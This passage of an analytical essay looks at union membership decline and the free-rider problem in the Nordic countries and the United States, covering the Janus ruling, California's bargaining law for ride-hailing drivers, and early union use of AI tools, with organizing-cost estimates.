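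Manual density kept falling after 2014, so the fees can't fully explain the decline. Employers had been hiring more people on temporary contracts, and immigrants rose to 35 percent of manual workers. Foreign-born and Swedish-born manual workers had equal union density in 2006, but by 2025 only 51 percent of the foreign-born were members, against 63 percent of the Swedish-born. If every manual worker now joined at the Swedish-born rate, density would still have dropped 14 points, so the changing mix of workers accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points lost.

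The Swedish equivalent of YTK is the unions' own funds. Kjellberg compares each fund's membership with its union's and finds that about 18 percent of the people in union funds seem to belong only to the fund. The share is 75 percent in hotels and restaurants and 54 percent in transport. The unions administer insurance for these people but receive no dues from them.

| | Finland | Denmark | Sweden |
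|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | A fund open to all trades, from 1992 | Any fund may recruit in any trade, from 2002 | Higher fund fees and no tax relief, from 2007 |
| Main rival and its latest membership | YTK, 530,000 | Alternative unions, 420,000 | Alfa-kassan, 173,000 |
| Density before the change | 85% (1993) | 72% (2000), without alternative unions | 77% (2006) |
| Latest density | 51% | 53% (2024), without alternative unions | 69% (2025) |

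Høgedahl and Kongshøj looked for other explanations for the differences between the three countries. Industry's share of employment fell by about the same amount in each, from around 25 to 20 percent, and economic growth does not match the pattern of union losses. These trends may still explain the decline that all three share. Bandau (2017) argues that laws passed under right-wing governments weakened the unions more than structural change did. This fits Sweden best, where the biggest loss came within two years after a single law, and Finland least, where the government only approved a fund that others had set up.

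### What the unions tried

From about 2007, many Swedish unions added income insurance, which Alfa-kassan didn't offer. The public system pays a percentage of earnings only up to a ceiling, so an engineer who loses her job can face a large drop in income. Income insurance tops up the benefit for people who earn more than the ceiling, typically bringing the total to around 80 percent of pay. By 2014 such schemes covered about 40 percent of the Swedish labour force. *Vad finns det för anledning att vara med i facket?* (Calmfors, Nederberg and Persson, 2021) analysed a survey in which insurance appeared to be the most important reason for belonging to a union, ahead of better wages and conditions.

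Unionen, the largest private-sector white-collar union, had 403,600 members in 2008 (Kjellberg 2025, *Trade unions in Sweden 2025*) and 632,600 at the end of 2025. Growth in white-collar jobs explains some of the increase, but union density among private white-collar workers also rose. The income insurance is probably a good part of the reason.

Topping up unemployment benefits worked much less well for the workers who most needed it. The building workers' union, Byggnads, launched its scheme in July 2008, just before the financial crisis. At one point nearly half its members were out of work. The insurance cost the union about 200 million kronor, and it closed the scheme in 2010. A union can afford to top up benefits only if few of its members claim at once, so the method suits office staff better than building workers.

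Gaining members also didn't give the unions more representatives. Sweden had about 360,000 elected union representatives in the mid-1990s and 278,000 in 2023. The number in white-collar unions fell from 207,000 to 144,000 although their membership was growing, and only about half of Unionen's members have a union club at work. In 2025 employers' associations complained that they had nobody to negotiate with at a growing number of workplaces. An association that recruits through insurance still has to find members who are willing to spend an evening reading a pay proposal.

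Active union clubs seem to help recruit members. The club at Dafgårds, a food manufacturer, helps foreign-born newcomers deal with the authorities and explains their rights to them. The club at a firm that cleans ferries in Stockholm has about 170 members, almost all born abroad. Kjellberg recommends this approach, but these are success stories, and nobody has measured how many members it would recruit elsewhere.

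The evidence on lower prices is the most limited. The Danish union HK, which organizes shop and office workers, changed its dues rules in 2024 and gained nearly 3,000 members the next year after a long decline. Ibsen and Arnholtz say only that the new rules may be the reason. A traditional union has to be careful with price cuts because it must still fund bargaining, and a cut also goes to every member who would have stayed without it.

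### What an AI-run rival would inherit

An AI-run service could follow the same path as YTK, which began with one standard product, attracted young people who had not yet chosen, and added legal help 14 years later. It could probably move faster, since YTK needed a decade to reach 200,000 members and many workers already use an AI assistant.

The Nordic unions' advantage in keeping members depended on public money. The state paid most of the cost of unemployment insurance, and the unions lost that advantage when the state let other suppliers offer the same benefit. No government has given unions a similar position in workplace advice, so they have less to lose to an AI service. But advice is also a weaker reason to join than a monthly income after losing a job.

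AI software can process claims more cheaply for Swedish unions and their rivals, but it can't reduce what the insurer has to pay people who are out of work. Those payments made the Byggnads scheme fail. Unionen's insurance is affordable because few office workers lose their jobs. If AI displaced many of them, the insurance would become both more attractive and harder to pay for.

The Nordic rivals could also ignore bargaining because traditional unions were doing it. In Sweden, 55 percent of private-sector manual workers belonged to a union in 2024, but collective agreements covered 89 percent, since an agreement applies to everyone in its field at a workplace that has signed one. Agreements signed by traditional unions often cover members of Denmark's alternative unions too. A worker who leaves her union keeps her negotiated wage. An AI adviser would be in the same position as these rivals,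 and much of its advice might explain how to claim what a union had won.

Swedish collective agreements can keep covering workers long after many have left their unions, partly because employers' associations include firms and public bodies with about 90 percent of all employees. Kjellberg expects trouble eventually, particularly in private services, and thinks low membership already helps to explain why some employers break agreements they have signed. By the time wages visibly suffered, the unions might have lost the staff and strike funds they would need to recover. The rival would have no reason to step in and take on a levy of its own.

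A large membership can also give such a rival political influence. Johnny Nim, the founder of Det Faglige Hus, has argued that its growing membership entitles it to more say over the Danish labour market. Ibsen and Arnholtz note that it is unclear whether the organization's 207,000 members expect it to represent them at all. An AI company with a million subscribers could make the same claim in a parliamentary hearing, with even less evidence of what those subscribers wanted.

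Two Nordic rules make it harder to benefit from a collective agreement without supporting the union that negotiates it. HK's agreements for private shop and office staff apply only where at least half the employees are organized. In a shop with 20 staff and ten members, one member leaving the union can end the agreement for everybody, so each member's contribution is noticeable in Olson's sense. The rule also leaves many workplaces without an agreement. Iceland, the only country with higher union density than Sweden, requires every employee to pay union fees, member or not, so a rival there can't offer its customers a way to avoid them. American law has moved in the opposite direction for government workers.

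## How law changes membership: the Janus ruling and California's ride-hailing drivers

Until 2018, unions in 22 American states could charge government employees who had declined to join. Mark Janus, who worked on child support cases for the state of Illinois, paid about $45 a month to AFSCME, a union of state and local government workers. The charge, called an agency fee, covered his share of the cost of bargaining. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that such fees violate the First Amendment. The majority reasoned that government pay and staffing are political questions, and that the state may not make anyone subsidize a position they reject.

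Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that preventing free riding was not a good enough reason for compulsory fees, and pointed out that unions of federal employees represented many workers without them. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that even employees who love their union have a reason to stop paying if they can get the same contract for free. Olson gave essentially the same explanation for why unions relied on compulsory membership.

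### Why the fee payers vanished and most members stayed

AFSCME's annual reports to the US Labor Department list about 112,000 fee payers for 2017 and about 2,200 for 2018. The number at the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which organizes care workers, cleaners and many public employees, fell from about 104,000 to fewer than 6,000. But AFSCME had roughly 1.3 million members and SEIU had 1.9 million, and both unions kept the great majority of them that year.

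Fee payers had already decided not to join, and after the ruling a public employer could not deduct money from their wages without their consent, so their payments stopped automatically. Members who wanted to stop paying had to resign, and some unions accepted cancellations only during a few weeks of each year. The unions had also had time to prepare, since a nearly identical case ended in a 4–4 tie in 2016, and AFSCME used the time before Janus to talk to its members one by one.

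The ruling made joining the union much more expensive relative to staying out, without a comparable rise in dues. Full dues were about $685 a year, and Janus paid a nonmember's fee of 78 percent of that. A colleague who joined paid only about $150 a year more than he did, and in return she could vote on the contract and use the members' benefits. After the ruling nonmembers paid nothing, so a member paid the full $685 more. Existing members who never reconsidered went on paying, but every new employee faced the larger difference, so membership losses would probably build up slowly.

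In the six years after the Janus ruling, the National Education Association, the largest teachers' union, shrank from about 3 million members to about 2.8 million. The share of government workers who belonged to unions fell from 34.4 percent in 2017 to 32.2 percent in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The national figure probably understates the effect of the ruling, because 28 states already had no mandatory union fees for nonmembers.

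### Right-to-work laws and Wisconsin's Act 10

States can also ban such fees in private companies, through right-to-work laws. In *Right-to-Work Laws, Unionization, and Wage Setting*, Nicole Fortin, Thomas Lemieux and Neil Lloyd (2022) studied the five states that adopted one after 2011. They compared these states with others before and after the change, and heavily unionized industries with lightly unionized ones. Five years after a law passed, union density was about 4 percentage points lower and wages about 1 percent lower.

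Wisconsin's public employees left their unions much faster. About half were members in 2011, when the state passed Act 10, and about a quarter were five years later. Unlike Fortin's estimate, this is a raw change, but the gap between the two is too wide for the difference in method to explain.

Besides ending the fees, Act 10 stopped public employers from collecting dues through the payroll, so members had to arrange their own payments. It made most employees pay more towards their pensions and health insurance, which left them with less money for dues. It also limited bargaining to base pay and capped rises at inflation unless local voters approved more, so members were paying for a union that could win very little. Right-to-work laws and *Janus* didn't limit what unions could bargain over, which is probably the main reason unions lose fewer members under them than under Act 10.

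The law also required each union to win a vote every year with the support of 51 percent of everyone it represented, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. Because one vote rarely decides such an election, the free-rider problem applied to voting as well as to paying dues.

Act 10 exempted police and firefighters from most of its restrictions. In December 2024 a county judge struck down much of the law because he found no good reason to treat them differently from other public employees. The law stayed in force during the state's appeal, and in February 2025 the Wisconsin Supreme Court declined to take the case before the appeals court had considered it.

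### California lets contractors bargain

Ride-hailing drivers had a more basic problem than free riding. Uber and Lyft treat them as independent contractors, and federal law gives only employees the right to bargain collectively. In 2019, California passed a law that would have made most drivers employees. The companies responded with Proposition 22, a ballot measure that exempted them from the law, and voters approved it in 2020. Leathley (2026), in *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official*, reports that the companies spent over $200 million promoting the measure.

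SEIU counts about 350,000 drivers in the state, while the California Governor's Office (2025) counts more than 800,000. To match the companies' spending, each driver would have had to contribute about $570 by the first count, or $250 by the second.

The drivers got their bargaining law in 2025 through a union that was already powerful. Unions had been fighting a bill to cut the insurance that ride-hailing companies must carry against underinsured drivers. Legislators brokered a deal in which Uber dropped its opposition to the bargaining bill, and both bills passed.

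The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1340* (2025) creates a single bargaining unit of all the drivers who work for the state's largest ride-hailing companies. Once 10 percent of active drivers have authorized an organization to represent them, the state's Public Employment Relations Board gives it a list of all active drivers with their phone numbers, email and home addresses, which the companies must supply. Once 30 percent have authorized it, the board waits 30 days and then certifies it as the sole representative of every driver, unless a rival group or a driver opposed to any union forces an election during that time by showing 30 percent support. If a majority of active drivers have authorized the organization, the board certifies it without the wait.

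The companies report everyone who has given at least 20 rides in the past six months, and the board counts drivers as active if they gave at least the median number of rides. About half of the people reported qualify, so 30 percent of active drivers is about 15 percent of the whole list. The legislature set the requirement this way because many people drive only briefly or occasionally and have less at stake.

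Sherman's *California rideshare union clears hurdle toward becoming second to represent US drivers* reports that the California Gig Workers Union, which SEIU supports, had passed 10 percent by June 2, 2026. The union then used the list to call and text drivers who had not signed. The board found on August 7 that the union had reached 30 percent, and certified it on September 9. An organizer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California Uber and Lyft drivers' union could be certified* (2026) said the drivers had spent thousands of hours calling, texting and meeting one another.

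Drivers have no factory gate where organizers can meet them, so the list probably helped the union a great deal, but nobody can tell from these dates how much. Drivers' authorizations stay valid for two years and the union could submit them gradually, so it may already have had many of the second batch.

### What the union still lacks

The law spares the union much of the work of finding and informing members. The union gets an updated list of drivers every quarter. The companies must send every recent driver a monthly notice with the union's contact details and tell each new driver that the union represents her. If a driver agrees to pay dues, the company deducts them through its app.

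But dues are voluntary, and the union must represent non-members too. Any contract will set minimum terms for all drivers at the covered companies, including those who pay no dues. After certification, the Los Angeles Times' *California clears the way for Uber and Lyft driver union* (2026) reported that tens of thousands of drivers had signed cards but that the union couldn't say how many had become members.

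The duty to represent everyone also takes away the incentive that has worked best for British teachers' unions, which defend only members against accusations. Drivers have a similar fear of deactivation, when the company shuts them out of the app. The California law makes deactivations a subject of bargaining, so the union probably can't refuse to help a non-member appeal. It may not need non-members' dues for that, because the law lets a contract set up a separate fund to pay for representation in appeals and for other benefits. If the companies pay into that fund, it will cover the cost of representation but give drivers no reason to join the union.

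The union is also weakest on pay, which was the main concern of the drivers Leathley interviewed. If talks on a first contract fail, either side can ask for mediation after 210 days and then for arbitration. The arbitrator can impose terms on listed subjects, including deactivation appeals, paid leave, safety rules and what drivers are told about their earnings. For earnings above the Proposition 22 minimum, the arbitrator can only recommend terms, which the companies can refuse. Each company also keeps exclusive control of its pricing and algorithm.

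Rideshare Drivers United, an older drivers' group with more than 20,000 members by its own count, thinks these limits are serious. In its statement *Recognition Under AB 1340 Is One Step* (2026), the group estimates that drivers earn on average less than $6 an hour after expenses and unpaid waiting, though the figure depends on how waiting time is counted. It argues that New York City's drivers have done better through a minimum rate per mile and minute, which they won from regulators without a right to bargain. In the San Francisco Chronicle's *Uber and Lyft sign off on deal* (2025), William Gould, a former chair of the National Labor Relations Board, said the companies' support made him question whether the law would produce unionized drivers. Drivers got a union within a year, but his doubt may still prove right about the contract.

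Robotaxis are a further difficulty. The law covers only human drivers, so a company whose cars drive themselves has nobody for the union to represent. If a contract raises the cost of a human driver, some riders will switch to robotaxis.

### Massachusetts, a few months ahead

Massachusetts voters approved a similar system in 2024. The Massachusetts Department of Labor Relations (2026) certified the App Drivers Union in May 2026, the first such certification in the country.

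| | Massachusetts | California |
|---|---|---|
| How the law passed | Ballot measure, 2024 | Legislature, after a deal with the companies, 2025 |
| First threshold (share of active drivers) | 5%, reached by December 2025 | 10%, reached by June 2026 |
| Threshold for certification | 25% | 30% |
| Wait for rivals or opponents | 7 days | 30 days |
| Drivers | About 70,000 | 350,000 (SEIU) or 800,000 (state) |
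| Certified | May 2026 | September 9, 2026 |
| Contract | Some tentative agreements, none on pay | Survey of drivers planned, then bargaining |

In Massachusetts, much work remains after certification. More than 100 drivers sit on the bargaining committee, and the sessions run in ten languages. The union's acting head told CBS News, in *Massachusetts Uber and Lyft drivers demand better pay, protections*, that progress was slower than he would like and that the talks had not yet reached "economics". Software could do some of the translation, but the delay seems to come from two companies that have little reason to hurry. Illinois has also passed a law of this kind, according to Mondaq's *California And Illinois Expand Collective Bargaining Rights For Rideshare Drivers* (2026).

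### Why one firm may set a price and a thousand sellers may not

Without such laws, drivers who agreed among themselves not to work below a certain rate could be breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to fix prices, and drivers who are separate businesses are competitors. Employees' unions are exempt. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against about 100 self-employed lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused new cases from poor defendants until the city paid them more. Their cause was popular and the old rates were low, but the Court treated the boycott as ordinary price-fixing.

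States can shelter such agreements from antitrust law under a doctrine that began with *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a case about California raisin growers. The state must clearly intend to replace competition and must actively supervise the result. Seattle tried to let drivers bargain in 2015, but a federal appeals court found in 2018 that its plan met neither requirement, because the state had not authorized it and city officials did the supervising. Much of the California law is designed to meet these requirements. The legislature declared its intent to use the exemption, and the board must approve every agreement. The board's general counsel checks, among other things, that the two sides bargained at arm's length and that the agreement restrains competition no more than the legislature contemplated.

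The legal scholar Sanjukta Paul (2020) argues in *Antitrust as Allocator of Coordination Rights* that antitrust law decides who may coordinate, as well as protecting competition. When a company's managers set one price for everything its thousands of workers sell, courts treat that as the act of a single seller, but they treat a price agreement among the same number of independent sellers as a conspiracy. Paul thinks lawmakers and judges chose to draw the line at the edge of the firm, and that this choice favours people who control others over people who cooperate as equals. Ride-hailing is her best example, because Uber sets the fares of drivers it describes as independent businesses.

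The usual reply is that a firm does more than set prices. It combines equipment, staff and risk to produce something the workers could not produce separately, and other firms can undercut it. If all the sellers in a market agree on a price, customers have no other seller to turn to. Christopher Knittel, an economist at MIT, told CBS News that riders typically bear some of the cost when drivers' pay goes up. A broad exemption for small sellers would also cover people who need it less than drivers do, such as specialist doctors.

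These objections are strong against a general right to fix prices, but they don't justify the present line between employees and contractors very well. American law already makes exceptions. Farmers, for example, have been allowed to market crops jointly since 1922. Courts also don't always treat contractors as businesses. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that jockeys in Puerto Rico who refused to race because of their pay were in a labour dispute, even though they were independent contractors. State supervision, as in California, seems a reasonable compromise, because someone other than the sellers has to approve the price.

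AI makes the line matter more. If a translation company runs 10,000 AI agents and gives them all the same price list, the law treats it as one seller. But suppose 10,000 self-employed translators tell their AI assistants to work out a common minimum rate. The assistants might settle it overnight, which would have been almost impossible before, and the translators would then risk prosecution. Delegating the agreement to software is no defence. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords, alleging that it helped them to align their prices. The case shows why enforcers would be wary of a wider exemption, since easier coordination is as useful to landlords as to tenants.

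### Bargaining over information

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, want journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users to bargain jointly with AI developers over the use of what they produce. They reason that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. In the past, frictions such as the time needed to extract what was useful from a large body of text kept the price higher. AI removes much of this friction, which lowers the reward for producing anything new. Vincent and colleagues expect the gains to go to whoever has the most capital and computing power.

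They propose trusted intermediaries, each representing a large group of producers, to negotiate payment, reporting and limits on how developers use the material. They ask competition authorities to declare such joint ventures lawful, and note that American states might also shelter them under the *Parker* doctrine. They want researchers to improve methods for estimating how much a body of data contributes to a model, so that both sides know what they are bargaining over. They doubt that regulation alone would be enough, because AI companies have political influence and rules are hard to coordinate between countries.

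This would give members a better selective incentive than the California drivers have, because an intermediary could pay licence fees only to those who had joined. But the threat to withhold work is weak. No developer would miss one writer's work, and if half the writers in a field held out, the developer could buy from the other half or use what it had already collected. The plan therefore looks most promising for new information from a few sources, such as fresh scientific data or local news, where a coalition could cover most of the supply. Groups that small are easier to organize anyway. Smaller AI developers may also find the fees harder to pay than the largest ones would. The paper proposes such a coalition but reports no trial of one.

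Rideshare Drivers United similarly claims, on behalf of its members, that robotaxis navigate using data that human drivers generated over more than ten years without being paid for it. It gives no evidence for this. The drivers' union would also find the issue hard to bargain over, since the companies keep control of their software.

### A law of organizing, and the objections to it

In *Constructing Countervailing Power* (2021), the law professors Kate Andrias and Benjamin Sachs would extend the methods of labour law to other groups, including tenants, debtors and people who receive welfare benefits. They begin with research by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that when rich and poor Americans want different things, policy does not follow the wishes of the poor at all. Researchers have found an exception where ordinary people belong to mass organizations that are active in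 politics. Many reformers would limit campaign spending or lobbying, but the courts have blocked many such limits. Andrias and Sachs would instead use law to help mass organizations form, with rules on funding, meeting places, information and protection for participants.

A legislature could help the tenants who want a rent law by requiring landlords to give a tenants' association the names and contact details of everyone in a building, and to collect dues with the rent and pass them on if a tenant asks. It could also forbid landlords to evict people for organizing and require them to negotiate. These rules would give tenants roughly what California has given its drivers, and would leave the same free-rider problem. The state would struggle to make every tenant pay dues. Opponents of compulsory dues would cite *Janus* and a 2014 ruling in which the Supreme Court refused to let Illinois require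 fees from home-care aides who were not full public employees.

The Economic Policy Institute, a research group with close ties to unions, argues in its 2026 brief *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and need a union to act on that knowledge. The institute notes that some unions have already won limits on surveillance and protection against losing jobs to AI, and it recommends bills such as the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, which the House of Representatives passed in 2020 and 2021 but the Senate did not. The act would let private employers and unions agree on compulsory fees even in right-to-work states, count many more contractors as employees for bargaining, and send deadlocked first contracts to binding arbitration. It could not restore the fees that *Janus* ended, because Congress can't override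 the Court's reading of the Constitution.

The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups object that the PRO Act would take away contractors' flexibility, and that an arbitrator who imposes a contract doesn't have to live with the consequences. Uber also raised the flexibility argument in California, where the law keeps drivers as contractors and protects their choice of when to work. The objection to arbitration has some merit, but without arbitration a company can outlast a new union by never agreeing to a contract. California lets the arbitrator bind the companies only on a limited list of subjects.

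Opponents also argue that such laws override individual choice. Janus did not consider himself a free rider, because he did not want what the union was pursuing. Before AB 1340 passed, Proskauer, a law firm that represents employers, asked whether most drivers supported it. Nobody has found out, because a union that passes 30 percent support needs no election unless someone else also gathers 30 percent. California in effect treats a driver's silence as consent to the union, whereas Wisconsin counts an employee's silence against it.

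Some drivers who want a union also complain that the law limits their choice. Rideshare Drivers United collected thousands of signatures under the law but never qualified, because an organization must have experience negotiating union contracts or belong to one that does. It had none, since contractors had never been allowed to bargain. It says it couldn't join an established union either, because SEIU had claimed the sole right to organize California's drivers within the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. The experience rule keeps out groups that don't know how to manage a contract, and a separate rule bars groups set up by the companies. But the experience rule also left drivers to choose between SEIU's union and no union.

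Drivers who dislike the result can eventually vote the union out. They cannot challenge it during its first year, or for up to three years once a contract is in force, except in a 30-day window before the contract expires. At other times, 30 percent of active drivers can call a vote, and the union must win a majority of the votes cast. Its opponents would have to find those drivers without the companies' driver list, which only the certified union receives.

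## Unions that use AI to serve and recruit members

California gives its drivers' union a list of the people the union wants to recruit. Most unions have to find, inform and recruit members at their own expense, and some have begun using AI to reduce these organization costs. So far they have mostly built prototypes, pilots and office tools.

### What unions have built

The Public and Commercial Services Union (PCS), which represents British civil servants, trains its workplace representatives (reps) to ask colleagues to join. A rep may not have to do this until some time after the course, and some find the first attempt daunting. The TUC's *Augmenting union education with AI* describes RepCoach, a chatbot that PCS and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, commissioned so that reps could practise in the meantime. RepCoach plays a fictional colleague in a typed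 conversation about joining, and the rep then gets feedback based on the union's training materials. Because the colleague is fictional, nobody is likely to mistake an odd reply for the union's official advice.

The developers tested RepCoach with nine reps in one-to-one interviews. All nine saw value in it, including some experienced reps who said they still needed the practice. But the project paid them a little for their time, and nobody checked whether reps who practised went on to recruit more people. A trial that gave the tool to half of a few hundred newly trained reps could test this fairly cheaply.

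Teachers can usually contact their union only at lunchtime or after school, so enquiries pile up at those hours. The TUC's *How are unions using AI?* reports that the teachers' union NASUWT put a chatbot on one of its advice pages to answer factual questions about working conditions. The chatbot composes answers only from text the union has already approved. The developers spent much of their time working out what teachers meant by their questions. They also worked with the union's contact centre so that the chatbot could recognise some of what a trained adviser would, and tell a teacher who may be facing bullying where to get help.

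The Utility Workers Union of America has gone furthest in using AI on its records. In *AI on the Union Side*, its executive vice president, Patrick Dillon, describes how Local 1-2, a branch with nearly 8,000 members, used AI to convert years of grievances (formal complaints that the employer has broken the contract) into standard records. Each record lists the dates, contract clauses, supervisors and settlement, so officers can see, for example, that one supervisor is behind a run of disciplinary cases. The national union has begun to add AI to its contract database, so that a negotiator will be able to search for "contracting out" and read what other locals have won. Local 18007 is planning a chatbot that would answer members' questions from the local's contract.

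In July 2018 HuffPost reported on WorkIt, an app from OUR Walmart, a group that campaigned for Walmart workers but said it wasn't trying to unionize them. WorkIt used IBM's Watson software to match common questions, such as those about paid leave or the dress code, to answers the group had prepared. It also had chat rooms, and it showed organizers which issues mattered most and who was ready to speak out.

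| Tool | Human check | Stage | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS practice chatbot | Reps hold every real conversation | Prototype | All nine testers liked it |
| NASUWT advice chatbot | Staff approve the text and handle all casework | Pilot | None reported by the TUC |
| Utility Workers' grievance records | Stewards and staff still investigate and argue the cases | Files converted at one local | None |
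| Utility Workers' contract database | Negotiators can check the clause that each search result cites | Begun | None |
| Utility Workers' contract chatbot | Stewards take complex questions | Planned at one local | None |
| WorkIt (2018) | Staff and volunteers answered the harder questions | In use at OUR Walmart, with a Washington State union starting a test | No count of recruits |

Dan Schlademan, who launched OUR Walmart, said the app had helped the group deliver a petition from 100,000 Walmart employees to the company's headquarters in 2017. The following January, Walmart announced a higher starting wage and changes to family leave. The campaign may have contributed, but HuffPost's report gives no way to separate the app's effect from that of the group's Facebook groups, which had more than 100,000 members. Carmen Rojas, whose organization funded projects to build workers' power, told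 HuffPost that she had yet to see an app change much for workers. "Our most successful projects have had zero technology tied to them," she said.

Most unions are less advanced than these. At a TUC workshop, participants mostly said their unions were still testing AI, often through staff and reps experimenting on their own, with or without approval. The professionals' union Prospect has a more formal trial, in which staff use Microsoft's Copilot to write minutes and spreadsheet formulas, but it keeps the software away from members.

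### What chat groups did for trust and participation

There is better evidence on an earlier set of cheap tools. For *Organizing in the Digital Age*, Reiber, Chator and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 American union members in early 2025 about organizing through Signal, Discord, WhatsApp and Slack. The members came from six unions covering universities, technology, legal services, food and entertainment, and union staff. The researchers, who are also labour organizers, recruited mainly through their own contacts and only among people who already used such tools, so people who had given up on them altogether are probably under-represented.

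Chat groups worked well for sending files, sharing news and taking quick polls. They also connected people who would not otherwise have met. In one restaurant union, a worker from an isolated back-of-house bar became close to colleagues he knew only from the chat. At a mostly remote technology company, organizers posted in the union's Slack about how management was breaking the contract, and the number of people taking part in organizing discussions tripled.

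Recruiting by text was harder. An experienced organizer said that a good recruiter can sit in silence and wait for an answer, which doesn't work when she can't see the other person. A technology worker who received recruiting messages said they made her feel "kind of icky". Some organizers at her company responded by inviting colleagues for coffee or a video game before mentioning the union.

Participation suffered because members were overwhelmed by messages (one could miss a hundred in an hour) and arguments grew worse in writing. In the restaurant union, one quarrel over a strike became so bitter that every member the researchers interviewed left the Discord. An AI summary would help with the volume of messages, but probably not with the quarrels. Almost everyone in the study found it hard to build a consensus online, because people could post their opinions without listening to anyone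 else's. One graduate worker said that her newer colleagues wanted to vote by clicking a link, and she feared they would come to see the union as a service they had signed up for. This fits Ostrom's finding that promises sent by computer are less effective than those made in person.

Members also worried that employers could read union messages on company devices, and some members of one union said posts in its Slack had led to layoffs.

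Digital tools gave ordinary members more control. At one university, an elected committee of workers ran the union's Discord without the paid staff. Members there also built their own membership database because they disliked the national union's. Reiber and colleagues note that all the unions they studied were already heavily worker-led, so the tools may have reinforced an existing habit.

### What it costs to organize one worker

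The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) reports that 14.7 million of 146.7 million American employees were union members in 2025. This is a union density of 10.0 percent, down from 20.1 percent in 1983. Density in 2025 was 32.9 percent in the public sector and 5.9 percent in the private sector. The bureau collected no data for October because of the government shutdown, so small changes from 2024 mean little.

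Social Policy's *How to Scale-up Union Organizing* (2025), an excerpt from a book by the labour scholar Eric Blanc, puts the average cost of organizing one worker at $2,020 to $4,012. The estimate counts workers who gain a union, some of whom will never pay dues. Unions in these campaigns often aim for one paid organizer for every hundred workers.

Neither Blanc nor the unions above divide that cost by task, so the table divides it using invented figures. These figures assign most of the money to staff time because staff do most of the work. The savings are also assumptions, and fairly generous ones for the routine tasks.

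| Task | Cost per worker | Saving from AI | Cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the employer and listing its workers | $300 | Half | $150 |
| Leaflets, translation and routine questions | $300 | Two-thirds | $100 |
| Records, schedules and reports | $300 | Two-thirds | $100 |
| Legal filings and hearings | $600 | A quarter | $450 |
| Training leaders in the workplace | $400 | A quarter | $300 |
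| Conversations, meetings and home visits | $1,100 | None | $1,100 |
| Total | $3,000 | 27 percent | $2,200 |

AI doesn't save money on recruiting conversations because workers have to trust the recruiter, and the interviews suggest that trust is hard to build even when workers are messaging with a real colleague. A tool like RepCoach could make these conversations more successful and so lower the cost per worker recruited, but no one has measured that yet.

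### How much recruiting keeps density steady

Two Princeton scholars, the economist Henry Farber and the sociologist Bruce Western, provided an accounting framework for this question. As Farber and Western, in *Round Up the Usual Suspects*, explain, private-sector density changes for two reasons. Jobs in unionized companies grow faster or slower than other jobs, and unions organize new workplaces. A simplified version of that accounting gives the number of new members that unions need each year to keep density constant:

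*N* = *M* × (*g* − *u*)

Here *M* is current membership, *g* is the growth rate of all jobs and *u* is the growth rate of the jobs that are already unionized. If unionized jobs grow as fast as the rest, unions can hold their share without recruiting anybody. If those jobs shrink while others grow, unions have to organize continually to keep the same share.

The private sector has 7.4 million union members. *Is Labor at the Point of No Return?*, a New Labor Forum article by Chris Brooks, chief of staff to the president of the United Auto Workers, assumes that total employment grows by 0.4 percent a year and that unionized workplaces lose no jobs. Under those assumptions, unions need about 30,000 new members a year to keep pace with job growth. More workers than that have to win recognition, because some employers never agree to a first contract. Brooks assumes that 60 percent of workers who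 win recognition get a contract, and that it takes 465 days on average.

Private-sector union density has fallen by about 0.1 percentage points a year for two decades, which at today's employment is about 125,000 members a year. Brooks's assumptions imply that it should be rising. About 94,000 workers won union elections run by the National Labor Relations Board in 2024, the most since 2001. If 60 percent of them get contracts, that is about 56,000 workers, nearly twice the number those assumptions require.

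The likely explanation is that unionized jobs have been disappearing. Farber and Western attributed most of the decline in private-sector density between 1973 and 1998 to slower job growth in unionized firms, and little of it to changes in organizing. If the same is true now, unions need roughly 180,000 new members a year to hold steady, which is the 56,000 they gain plus their shortfall of 125,000. In the formula, that means unionized jobs are shrinking by about 2 percent a year. Unions may need somewhat fewer new members than this, because they organized fewer people in most of those twenty years than in 2024.

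### What AI savings would do to density

If unions keep spending $282 million a year, they can organize 94,000 workers at $3,000 each. The next table shows what the same money would buy at a lower cost per worker, assuming 60 percent of the workers still get contracts.

| Case | Cost per worker | Workers organized a year | Extra members under contract | Yearly effect on private density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
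| Now | $3,000 | 94,000 | – | – |
| AI savings as assumed above | $2,200 | 128,000 | 20,500 | +0.02 points |
| Everything except conversations is free | $1,100 | 256,000 | 97,000 | +0.08 points |
| Enough to stop the decline | $930 | 303,000 | 125,000 | +0.10 points |

The assumed savings would offset about a sixth of the yearly decline. If the old trend continued for ten years, private-sector union density would fall from 5.9 percent to about 5.1 percent with the savings, instead of 4.9. Density would still fall even if every task except talking to workers cost nothing, but that result depends on the invented figure of $1,100 for conversations. If conversations cost less than $930, making every other task free would stop the decline.

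A large one-off organizing effort would gain little more. Blanc cites an estimate that unions hold about $13.4 billion in liquid assets. Thirty percent of that would organize 1.33 million workers at the current cost, or about 1.83 million at $2,200 per worker. The additional 500,000 or so workers would raise union density across the whole economy by about a third of a percentage point.

Some drives have already cost far less than $930 without any AI. In the 1990s, one district of the Communications Workers of America relied on fellow workers to persuade 1,800 technical and clerical employees, at about $290 each in today's money. Workers at the fast-food chain Burgerville spent $40,000 on winning a contract that fully covered about 170 people, or $235 each. These drives were cheap because workers persuaded their colleagues unpaid, in their own time. They are also a handful of successes, probably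 in places where many workers were already keen. But the gap between $3,000 and $290 is much larger than any saving in the tables, which suggests that AI would help most by enabling more volunteers to do what paid organizers do now. RepCoach is a small step in that direction. The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has done something similar without it by quickly training workers to organize their own workplaces, and it organized 9,741 workers in 212 new units between 2018 and 2023.

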